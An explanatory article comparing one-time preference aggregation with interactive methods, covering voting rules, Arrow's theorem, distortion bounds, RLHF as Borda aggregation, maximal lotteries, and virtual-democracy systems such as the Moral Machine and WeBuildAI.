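# Static Preference Aggregation and Interactive Methods Compared

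## What separates collecting preferences once from keeping people involved?

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into one decision. Its formal study, social choice theory, began in the eighteenth century with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda and took off in the twentieth with Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Most of the theory assumes that people state their preferences once. In many actual decisions, however, people answer, see what the others said, and answer again.

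A committee with one post to fill and three candidates could choose in two ways. The members could each write down a ranking, hand it to the chair and go home, leaving the chair to apply a rule they agreed on beforehand. Or the chair could ask for favourites, read out the tally, ask particular members a few follow-up questions, and let anyone change their choice before making the offer. The two procedures can end in different appointments even with the same members and candidates.

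Static aggregation collects people's stated preferences once and combines them by a fixed rule, as when a committee files its rankings and leaves. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, note that the standard theory assumes fixed voters and alternatives, a single moment of decision, voters who can rank every alternative, and a central authority that sees all the rankings. In an interactive method, earlier answers affect what people see or have to answer next, and people may respond again. The distinction doesn't depend on the number of questions: a forty-item survey that is identical for everyone is static, while a two-question poll is interactive if the second question depends on the first answer.

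In AI research, the phrase "human in the loop" blurs the line between collecting preferences once and keeping people involved. It refers to a person who supplies judgments that a system uses. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) complain that writers apply it both to an annotator whom a learning system queries repeatedly and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test. A person is in the loop if the system can't produce output without that person's contribution, and "on the loop" if the system runs by default and the person can step in. The test is useful for questions of responsibility, but it doesn't distinguish one-time from continuing involvement, since a person whose sign-off is mandatory is in the loop whether they give it once or every day.

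The ambiguity is worst in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an objective that the human in the loop iteratively refines, and adds that this human need not be present continuously. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) classifies RLHF as interactive machine learning, where people supply information frequently. But RLHF can also use a single round of labelling. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this version "offline" and uses "online" for the version that keeps collecting preferences.

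Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran both. Offline, people judged only samples from the original model. Online, they kept judging samples from the model as it changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. On one summarization task labellers preferred the online result 71% of the time. On two tasks about writing style the versions came out level, at 50 to 50 and 52 to 48. The researchers' explanation is that a model which has moved far from its starting point produces text unlike anything the reward model learned from, and that the style tasks needed very little data in the first place. (The judges came from the same labelling company that had supplied the training labels, which the researchers themselves call a perilous way to measure quality.)

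### Nine voters, one ballot each

A small example from *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) lets readers compare methods on identical preferences. Letters here replace the paper's numbers.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A | C | B |
| 4, 5 | B | C | A |
| 6 | B | A | C |
| 7, 8, 9 | C | B | A |

A list of every participant's ranking, like this one, is called a preference profile. The plurality rule elects the alternative with the most first places. Here, three alternatives tie with three first places each. Ties go to the alphabetically first alternative, so A wins, although five of the nine voters put A last.

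The Borda count uses the whole ranking. On each ballot, an alternative gets one point for each alternative ranked below it, so here a first place is worth two points and a second place one. C gets six points from voters 7 to 9, three from voters 1 to 3 and two from voters 4 and 5, for a total of 11. B gets 9 and A gets 7.

Condorcet compared the alternatives in pairs. C beats A by 5 votes to 4 and B by 6 to 3, so C is the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. B also beats A, by 6 to 3, so A loses to both of the other alternatives even though it won the static plurality vote.

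The problem doesn't depend on the tie-break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a profile of 21 voters in which A has the most first places, with 8 against 7 and 6, but loses to each rival by 13 to 8. Borda had noticed the problem by 1784. The nine-voter example is also easy in another respect, because Borda and Condorcet agree about it. In a second profile from the same entry, with four candidates, C beats everyone head to head (B only by 11 to 10), but B has 44 Borda points to C's 38, partly because every voter prefers B to the weak candidate D. Philosophers and mathematicians still disagree about who should win in that case.

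Borda's rule also appears in RLHF, usually without anyone having chosen it. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the usual training method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the scores must put the responses in Borda order. Nine annotators with the preferences in the table would yield C, B, A, since C wins 11 of its 18 comparisons, B wins 9 and A wins 7. Real training has sparse data and less flexible models, so the match is looser. If developers first reduce each pair to its majority verdict, as many do, they get a different rule, which ranks responses by how many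 head-to-head contests they win.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

A group can't always elect the Condorcet winner, because there may not be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard case of three voters, who rank the alternatives A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, so whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another. The Borda count doesn't settle the choice either, because each alternative gets three points.

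Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered procedures that turn any preference profile into a group ranking, and laid down five conditions:

- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one alternative to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
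- How the group ranks two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With more than two alternatives, no procedure meets all five. Pairwise majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails on independence. In the nine-voter example, if voters 4 and 5 move C from second place to last, B's lead over A of 9 points to 7 becomes a three-way tie at 9, even though nobody has changed their ranking of A and B.

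Most theorists respond by weakening independence, but a great many rules satisfy the weaker condition, and they can produce different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a profile of 23 voters and three alternatives in which three well-known rules each elect a different winner.

Keeping people involved does not by itself get around Arrow's theorem. If the final group ranking depends only on people's initial rankings, it makes no difference whether they submit those rankings all at once or in pieces. Interaction could help if people learn something and change their rankings, or if they reveal how strongly they feel. Arrow left out strength of feeling because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people.

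### What interaction can do

"Interactive" covers at least five different activities, and they don't all make the same assumptions about preferences.

One difference is that keeping people involved allows adaptive elicitation, which means choosing each question in light of the answers so far and stopping when enough is known. Suppose the chair already knows the nine voters' favourites. Completing every ranking would take nine more answers, one per voter, but finding the Condorcet winner, C, can take as few as four. C has three sure votes against A and needs two more, which voters 4 and 5 supply. C also has three sure votes against B, and any two of voters 1 to 3 supply the rest. Finding the winner takes five answers if the chair starts with voter 6. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) applies the idea to recommendation, where old comparisons can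 be too patchy to show which users have similar tastes, and a few carefully chosen new ones help fill the gaps. This approach assumes fixed preferences, because an early answer has to remain true until the end.

In iterative voting, people see the current result and may change their ballots one at a time. Doodle scheduling polls and elections with published opinion polls work roughly this way. Voter 4 might switch from B to C after seeing that A is ahead. In the model that Kavner and Xia study, voters keep the same underlying rankings when they change their ballots, so this form of iterative voting also assumes fixed preferences.

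A group can also keep deciding while its membership and opinions change. Brandl and Brandt propose an urn of balls, each labelled with an alternative. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and picks the preferred alternative, which becomes the group's decision for that round. The voter relabels the losing ball to match and puts both back. Occasionally someone gives a randomly chosen ball a random label, so that no alternative disappears for good. With enough balls and rare random relabelling, the decisions over many rounds come close to a maximal lottery, a random choice among alternatives that no other random choice beats in expected majority margin. For the nine voters, the group picks C nearly every time. The theorem assumes a fixed profile, but the process can continue when preferences shift or voters come and go, and the urn then starts drifting toward the maximal lottery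 of the new profile.

Discussion is compatible with assuming either that preferences are fixed or that they can change. *Polis*, an online platform that *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes alongside voting methods, uses machine learning to map a group's opinions and find statements that opposed clusters both accept. If the aim of talking is to let people persuade one another, it is wrong to assume that their preferences are fixed. But Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, recommends discussion before labelling to reduce noise, which suggests that annotators already have a settled view and that talking only helps them report it.

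The last activity involves a single user. An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows, and the machine learns it while acting. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot assigns probabilities to possible goals and updates them after each human action. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant of this kind built for the video game Minecraft. When it once made the walls of a house too tall, the player broke a single block, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks. Assistance games in this standard form are about as interactive as a method can be, but they still assume fixed preferences, because the goal is drawn once at the start and does not change.

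*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes "static" preferences, meaning preferences that never change, whereas "static" in "static aggregation" describes the procedure. An interactive procedure can still assume static preferences, and three of the five activities normally do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and some time later she asks it for fast food. More data about what Alice wants won't settle whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her later request.

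### Three measures of comparison

The most obvious way to compare the methods is by the quality of their decisions. Quality is easy to judge for the nine voters because C wins on Borda points and in every head-to-head vote. In other cases these two standards can conflict, and rankings don't show how much people care. Theorists therefore also use distortion, a worst-case measure of the welfare a rule can lose by working with limited information.

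The second measure is the burden on people, which depends on how many answers a method needs and how hard each one is. Choosing between two balls from an urn is trivial compared with ranking a long list of candidates, but Brandl and Brandt concede that their urn process may need an excessive number of rounds before bad outcomes become acceptably rare. Burden can also affect quality, because tired annotators may give worse labels.

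The third is openness to manipulation, the chance that someone gains by misreporting a preference. No static rule that chooses among three or more alternatives is entirely safe unless it restricts what people may prefer, uses chance or lets one person decide. Interaction changes what manipulators know and how often they can act. In the urn process, a voter who cares only about the current round does best by choosing honestly, but one who looks further ahead may be able to skew later rounds by relabelling balls strategically.

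## How good is a decision made from preferences collected once?

A ranking shows which of two alternatives a person prefers, but not by how much. Voters 1 to 3 in the nine-voter example would cast the same ballots whether they badly wanted A or could hardly tell it from C. Groups still ask for rankings because people find it much easier to put options in order than to put numbers on them. But without knowing how strong the preferences are, a group may choose an alternative that does its members far less good than another would have.

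*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a case with two options. Half the participants prefer a and half prefer b, so the rankings don't favor either, and the rule happens to choose a. Suppose the people who prefer a are close to indifferent and value each option at about 1/2, while the people who prefer b value it at 1 and a at 0. The average value is then about 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b, so the group gets about a third of the welfare it would have had from b.

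Distortion measures how bad such losses can get. Let $W(x)$ be the total utility that all participants together get from alternative $x$, and let $f$ be the voting rule. Then

$$\text{distortion}(f)=\sup \frac{\max_x W(x)}{W(\text{winner under } f)}$$

where "sup" stands for the worst case over all sets of rankings and all utilities that fit them. A rule with distortion 1 would always find the best alternative. Theorists usually assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, so that nobody can dominate the total by having enormous ones.

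Under that assumption, A can be worth 4.5 times as much to the group as C in the nine-voter example. This happens if voters 1 to 3 care only about A, voters 4 and 5 care only about B, voter 6 values A and B equally and C not at all, and voters 7 to 9 value all three alternatives at almost exactly 1/3. A is then worth 4.5 in total and C is worth 1. C is still the safest choice on these ballots, because if either A or B were elected, the best alternative could be worth 5.5 times as much.

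### Rules that see only rankings

With m alternatives, the distortion of the best deterministic rule grows in proportion to m², and plurality achieves this. Its winner has at least 1/m of the first places, and each person who ranks an alternative first must value it at 1/m or more. With n people, the winner is therefore worth at least n/m², and no alternative can be worth more than n. Anshelevich and colleagues also describe ballots on which no deterministic rule can do better. All but two of the alternatives share the first places equally, and each of the remaining two comes second on half the ballots. Whichever alternative the rule elects, some utilities that fit the ballots make it nearly worthless and another worth a quarter of the maximum.

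The Borda count has no finite bound on distortion, the ratio of the best option's total utility to the winner's. Take three voters with the rankings A≻D≻B≻C, B≻D≻C≻A and C≻D≻A≻B. Every voter ranks D second, and D wins with 6 Borda points against 4 for each rival. But if each voter values only their first choice, D is worth nothing to anyone. D also beats every rival 2 to 1 head to head, so every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner picks D too and has no finite bound either.

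Distortion favours plurality, which is odd for a measure of quality, since plurality elected A in the nine-voter example although A lost to both rivals. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) counts this among the framework's drawbacks. Distortion measures a rule's worst case, which can be terrible but rare.

Rules that use chance do much better. One simple rule picks an alternative uniformly at random half the time, and otherwise picks with probabilities proportional to a score that gives 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Its distortion grows only slightly faster than √m, and no randomised rule's distortion can grow more slowly than √m. Chance helps because the worst case can no longer be built around a single predictable winner. The bounds also shrink if people answer a few questions about numerical values, or if preferences reflect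 distances between people and alternatives.

### Training a language model as an election

Static aggregation's largest use today is probably training language models on human judgments. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call RLHF the standard approach to aligning AI systems. In its one-round form, annotators compare pairs of responses, then take no further part in training. Conitzer and colleagues report that developers have recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and the data sets typically don't record which annotator gave which answer.

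Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which gives each response y a score r(y) and predicts that y beats z with probability

$$\sigma(r(y)-r(z)), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts a 73% win rate, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The language model then trains on these scores, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

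Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that this fit, with enough data and freely adjustable scores, puts responses in Borda order, as it did for the nine voters. Write P(y≻z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and average over the rivals z that y might face. If y's real average win rate is higher than the predicted one, raising r(y) improves the fit, and if it is lower, reducing r(y) does. At the best fit neither change helps, so

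$$\text{average of } P(y \succ z) \;=\; \text{average of } \sigma(r(y)-r(z))$$

The left side is y's Borda score, expressed as a win rate. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so ranking responses by Borda score gives the same order as ranking them by r.

For the nine voters, the best-fitting scores are about −0.30 for A, 0 for B and 0.30 for C. The model predicts that C beats A 65% of the time and B 58% of the time, but the true figures are 56% and 67%. The errors cancel, so C's average win rate is correct. A language model that first produced the three responses equally often would, after mild training on these scores, produce A 24% of the time, B 32% and C 44%. If training pushed ten times as hard, the same small differences in score would lead it to produce C 95% of the time.

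Borda scores favour broadly acceptable responses. A response that nearly everyone finds decent can outscore one that a majority prefers, and polarising responses rank lower. That may be what a developer wants from a general assistant. Critics of the Borda count object that it ranks bland candidates above distinctive ones with strong supporters and opponents.

Near-copies can also change the Borda winner, and language models produce many of them. Suppose someone adds B′, a paraphrase of B that all nine voters rank immediately below B. B's points rise from 9 to 18 and C's from 11 to 17, so B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

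### Maximal lotteries

The maximal lottery, the unbeaten random choice that the urn process approaches, uses the same comparisons and avoids some of these problems. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. In symbols, a maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p over the alternatives such that, for every other set of probabilities q,

$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y)\;\ge\;0$$

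In the three-voter majority cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, the lottery gives every alternative a probability of 1/3. The expected margin of a lottery p is (p(C) − p(B))/3 against A, (p(A) − p(C))/3 against B and (p(B) − p(A))/3 against C. These margins add up to zero, so if none is negative, all three are zero and the probabilities are equal.

The lottery's probabilities are less obvious when the margins in a cycle are unequal. In the 23-voter profile from Conitzer and colleagues, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. C is the Borda winner, but the lottery picks it least often. B gets the highest probability because it loses only to A, by one vote, and A loses to C by 7.

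For the nine voters the lottery isn't random at all. C beats both rivals, so any lottery that gave A or B some probability would lose to C on average, and the rule elects C with certainty. Adding the paraphrase B′ changes nothing, because C beats B′ as well, by 6 to 3. (Maximal lotteries ignore exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can sometimes affect them.)

Nash learning from human feedback applies the rule to language models. In its game, two versions of a model each produce a response, and the response people would prefer wins. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a version that no other version can beat on average. In practice, the model plays against versions of itself, and training uses a preference model, fitted to the collected comparisons, to pick the winner. The method doesn't use a reward model, which would force the responses into a single order.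 The people who supplied the comparisons don't have to answer more questions, so the method can still be static aggregation.

### How much welfare each method can lose

Gölz and colleagues compare the two methods by distortion. Each person in their model has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter η, the inverse temperature of the comparison model, determines how reliably people choose what they like better. The table gives the exact bounds for three values of η, with no limit on how far training may move the language model.

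| η | Chance of picking a response that is better by 0.2 | Best distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for reward-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 88% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as η rises and people choose the better response more reliably. When η is small, the chance of choosing x rises almost in proportion to how much better x is, so the totals reflect how strong people's preferences are. When η is 10, a person whose utilities differ by 0.5 picks the better response 99.3% of the time, and a person whose utilities differ by 1 does so practically always. Their answers look the same, so the data show little more than rankings. Even so, the bounds don't grow with the number of alternatives, unlike the bounds for rules that use only rankings.

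The best guarantee is exactly

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to η/2 once η reaches about 5. The maximal lottery achieves it. Reward-based training, which elects the Borda winner in this setting, has a worst case somewhere between about η and the order of η².

An example shows why no rule can do better when each person makes one comparison. Let η be 10. Just under 5% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses a and the large group leans very slightly against it, so every pair of responses splits people 50 to 50. The average utility of a is about 0.048, and that of any other response is about 0.0095. Although a is about five times as good as any other response, even infinitely many comparisons can't identify it, so a rule choosing from a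 long list of responses can only guess.

The guarantee for the maximal lottery rests on one inequality. If W now stands for average utility, any two responses satisfy

$$P(x \succ y)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac14 W(x)-\ell\, W(y)\right), \qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}$$

By definition the lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best response, so substituting the lottery for x and the best response for y makes the left side of the inequality nonnegative. The best response is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times as good as the lottery, which is the optimal bound given above. The proof for Borda compares the winner with the best response only through their records against other responses, so it has to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

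Real training also limits how far the model can drift from the original, which widens the gap. The maximal lottery keeps its guarantee when compared with the best model within the same limit. The worst case for reward-based training becomes exponential in η, and it is unbounded if the two responses in each comparison aren't drawn independently. The exponential example depends on people mostly judging comparisons that involve a response the original model almost never produces. This makes the scores of the other two responses unreliable, and training can choose only between those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is when the compared responses come from the original model.

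Losses on real preferences can be far smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person, with choices that followed the ratings exactly. Under those conditions η is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee, but Nash learning gave the worst-served of six overlapping groups a distortion of only 1.28. Serving coffees at random did better on this measure, at 1.12, because a single policy fitted to the whole population raised average welfare but lowered it for some groups. A method that used people's group membership reduced the figure to 1.08. Four coffees are a mild test, and the measurements didn't include reward-based training.

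### One question per person or two

Response a stays hidden from every rule in the example population partly because nobody answers twice. Collecting one answer per person can also hide how divided people are. Suppose two responses split annotators 50 to 50. Everyone might be indifferent and choose at random, or half might strongly prefer one response and half the other. The totals are the same in both cases. This matters to a developer because an indifferent public will accept either response, while a divided one might be better served by two versions of the system. A developer who cares about equality also needs to know how much a response's value varies from person to person. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first.

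Asking each person the same question again separates the two cases. About half of the indifferent annotators will switch, and hardly any of the committed ones will. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into an exact measure, which is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. It equals 2 × (1/2 − 0) = 1 for committed annotators who are evenly split, and 2 × (1/2 − 1/2) = 0 for indifferent ones.

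The calculation assumes that a person's underlying preference stays the same and that, given this preference, the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Annotators who remember a random choice and repeat it will appear to have a firm preference. Asking twice also can't distinguish people who don't care from people whose preference changes from moment to moment, so the form needs a "no preference" option.

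The two questions can also be about different pairs. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) represent each response as a list of features and each person as a list of weights on those features. They prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences in a population, because they show which answers go together. One comparison is enough only to find the response with the highest average utility. These results are compatible with those of Gölz and colleagues because Ge and colleagues assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that researchers can pose a comparison in any direction to as many people as they need. They also assume that everybody's weights have the same overall size, which rules out a population where a few people care intensely and many hardly care about anything.

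Without such structure, two answers may be too few. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) let utilities vary freely across people and tasks and ask how many times each person must repeat the same comparison to make a ranking by average utility possible. The necessary number grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two alternatives, but the simplest estimation method needs a number that grows as 1/Δ². People rarely answer the same comparison that many times. In early 2024, the public site LM Arena, where visitors compare anonymous language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

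More answers help only if the rule takes into account who gave them. Gölz and colleagues show that Borda and maximal lotteries have the same worst case of at least about η/2 no matter how many comparisons each person supplies, because both rules pool the answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that most practical learning methods can't use anonymous data to consistently estimate how much annotators differ, but they can do so with pairs of answers linked to the same person.

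None of this requires an interactive method, since a form with two fixed questions is still static. Other remedies need only a single comparison. Ge and colleagues show that, in their model, asking whether a person strongly prefers one response can replace the second question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to recover the average preference, which works if everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) keeps the same form but changes the calculation to find the direction of average utility, under weaker assumptions than are needed to separate the types of people. Much of the loss from static aggregation therefore comes from collecting too little or discarding the link between answers, and a better form could avoid it.

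### The case for collecting preferences once

A static method can give everyone the same questions. In the opening example, a chair who stops asking once C is sure to win may need a second answer from only four of the nine members. The result is the same as if all nine had given one, but the other five might reasonably feel that the chair took less interest in them. When everyone fills in the same form, nobody gets extra influence by having more time or because an algorithm rated their next answer as more useful.

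Outsiders can also check the result. Anyone with the nine ballots can recount C's 11 points, and anyone with a file of comparisons can apply another rule to it and see whether the winner changes. This is a reason to fix the rule beforehand, since an organiser could otherwise try several and keep the one that gives the winner they prefer. An interactive procedure is harder to rerun, because people might have seen different questions under a different rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest framing such audits in terms of the conditions of social choice theory, so that an auditor can test whether a trained system treats participants alike or respects unanimous preferences.

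Collecting preferences once also requires little effort from participants. Each person in the coffee study supplied one simulated comparison, and the resulting policy could serve new people who had made no comparisons. If a decision is minor or there are millions of participants, avoiding another round of consultation may justify a modest loss of welfare.

Theorists can prove some properties of a fixed rule in advance. Wojtowicz and colleagues study systems whose decisions affect many people, and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They show that a rule which picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. When all participants want the same thing, the rule also gives it to them. The same framework yields rules that maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any individual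 or group, so a developer can state the cap before collecting any preferences.

These proofs apply to the exact rule, which a trained model may only approximate. The Borda count never ranks a response above one that every voter prefers to it, but a reward model can. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model scores all responses with one shared set of parameters, so a change that improves the fit on many comparisons can reverse the order of a pair on which all annotators agree. An and Du warn that such violations can go unnoticed when training encourages a property without enforcing it.

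## Can a learned model of each person vote in that person's place?

The usual training method pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model. An alternative, called virtual democracy, fits a separate model to each person and has the models vote on each decision. People answer questions once, as in any static method, but their models can then vote on thousands of cases that nobody anticipated.

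Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo help a food charity decide which pantry gets each donation. They consider the volunteer's driving time and the poverty rate around the pantry. The charity asks each of them to choose between pairs of imaginary pantries. Ana would choose a pantry that is 10 minutes closer over one whose area has a poverty rate 15 percentage points higher, but not over one where it is 25 points higher. For Ana, then, each extra minute of driving offsets between 1.5 and 2.5 points of poverty. If we take 2 as the rate, Ana's model scores a pantry as its poverty rate minus twice the driving time in minutes. Ben's answers suggest a rate of 1. Cleo ignores driving time, so Cleo's rate is 0.

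Then a real donation arrives, and three pantries could take it.

| Pantry | Driving time | Poverty rate | Ana's model | Ben's model | Cleo's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 min | 10% | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| East | 15 min | 25% | −5 | 10 | 25 |
| South | 25 min | 32% | −18 | 7 | 32 |

Each model ranks the pantries by score, and the Borda count gives East 4 points, South 3 and North 2. East gets the food, although nobody answered a question about this donation. According to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), a common shortcut is to average the models and choose the option the averaged model ranks first. The average rate here is 1, the same as Ben's, so the shortcut also picks East.

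### The Moral Machine

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from the answers of 1.3 million people. The answers came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. A session has 13 dilemmas, each with two groups of possible victims. The researchers fitted 23 weights to each visitor's answers, for features such as the number of victims and whether they were crossing legally. Running a million models would take too long in an emergency, so the researchers averaged the weights beforehand.

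Averaging also makes the choice of voting rule almost irrelevant. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that plurality, the Borda count and other common rules, applied to the averaged model, all choose the option with the highest average score. The rules agree only because averaging has already removed the disagreements between voters that can lead them to choose different winners.

The averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of test cases with two options, and in 95.1% with ten. These figures measure only the effect of averaging, since nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in the test cases. In a simulation with known preferences, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter led to the right group choice 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 comparisons. Moral Machine visitors made about 14 comparisons each. The researchers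 expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people, which is plausible for random errors but not for errors that visitors share.

Even if the model predicts the vote perfectly, the winning choice might not be the right thing for the car to do. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the approach uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues reply, in effect, that ethicists still haven't agreed on principles after centuries of trying, and that people's pooled opinions can guide a machine in the meantime.

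### Donated food and donated kidneys

Some of the same researchers then tried virtual democracy with people who had a stake in the outcome. Their 2019 project, WeBuildAI, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food to organisations such as shelters and pantries. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, and a fifth of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The 23 participants represented the staff, donors, recipients and volunteers. Each made 40 to 50 comparisons involving eight factors, including travel time, poverty and the time since a recipient's last donation.

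Building the models was more interactive than the voting that followed. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, see where these disagreed with the fitted model, and choose which should represent them. Of the 15 who reached this choice, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules. One shelter director chose the rules, even though they predicted 76% of the director's new answers and the fitted model predicted 90%, because the director thought policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case reactions. Across participants, the fitted models predicted between 56% and 94% of new answers.

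On average, the participants gave the staff 46% of the voting power, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The researchers then reran five months of records, covering 1,760 donations, with the models choosing the recipients. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all recipients get the same amount and 100 when one gets everything, fell from 68 to 42, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Choosing recipients at random would have lowered the coefficient further, to 32, so a more even distribution is not much of an achievement by itself. But under the models' choices more food also went to poorer areas, which would not have happened with random choice.

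*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used a simpler, related method. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants. When several solutions tie, the exchange has to decide which patients to favour. The researchers asked 289 people to judge all 28 pairings of eight patient profiles. Participants chose a 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness in 94% of comparisons, and an otherwise identical 70-year-old in 56%.

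Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into a single set of weights for breaking ties, so no models of individual people voted. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if 90% of people prefer a young patient to an old one, that doesn't make treating the young patient nine times as valuable. But in simulations the exact weights hardly mattered as long as they put the profiles in the same order. Using weights at all made a large difference to patients whose pair had a blood-type combination in low demand.

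### Language models as stand-ins

These systems score options on a fixed list of features, which doesn't work when the options are policy proposals written in ordinary language. Procaccia's Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026) describes generative social choice, a newer approach than WeBuildAI that can handle such options. It uses two kinds of query. The first takes a participant's survey answers and a new statement, and predicts how satisfied the participant would be with it. The second takes a group and a number r, and returns the statement that makes the r-th most satisfied member as satisfied as possible. A system can therefore find proposals that no participant wrote. The theoretical guarantees assume perfect answers to both queries, so in practice the results depend on how well the language model predicts people.

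In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on several hundred people's pooled choices between kidney patients. It predicted individuals' choices less well than small models trained on each person's own answers. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do. Pooling also put GPT-2 at a disadvantage, because a model that votes in a person's place has to learn how that person differs from the rest.

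### Would people give the same answers again?

A model trained on one afternoon's answers can vote in a person's place for years only if those answers stay valid. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking the same people the same questions about which patient should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the layout. In the larger of their two studies, only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. Participants chose the same patient about 99% of the time in three easy cases, but in three contested cases, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

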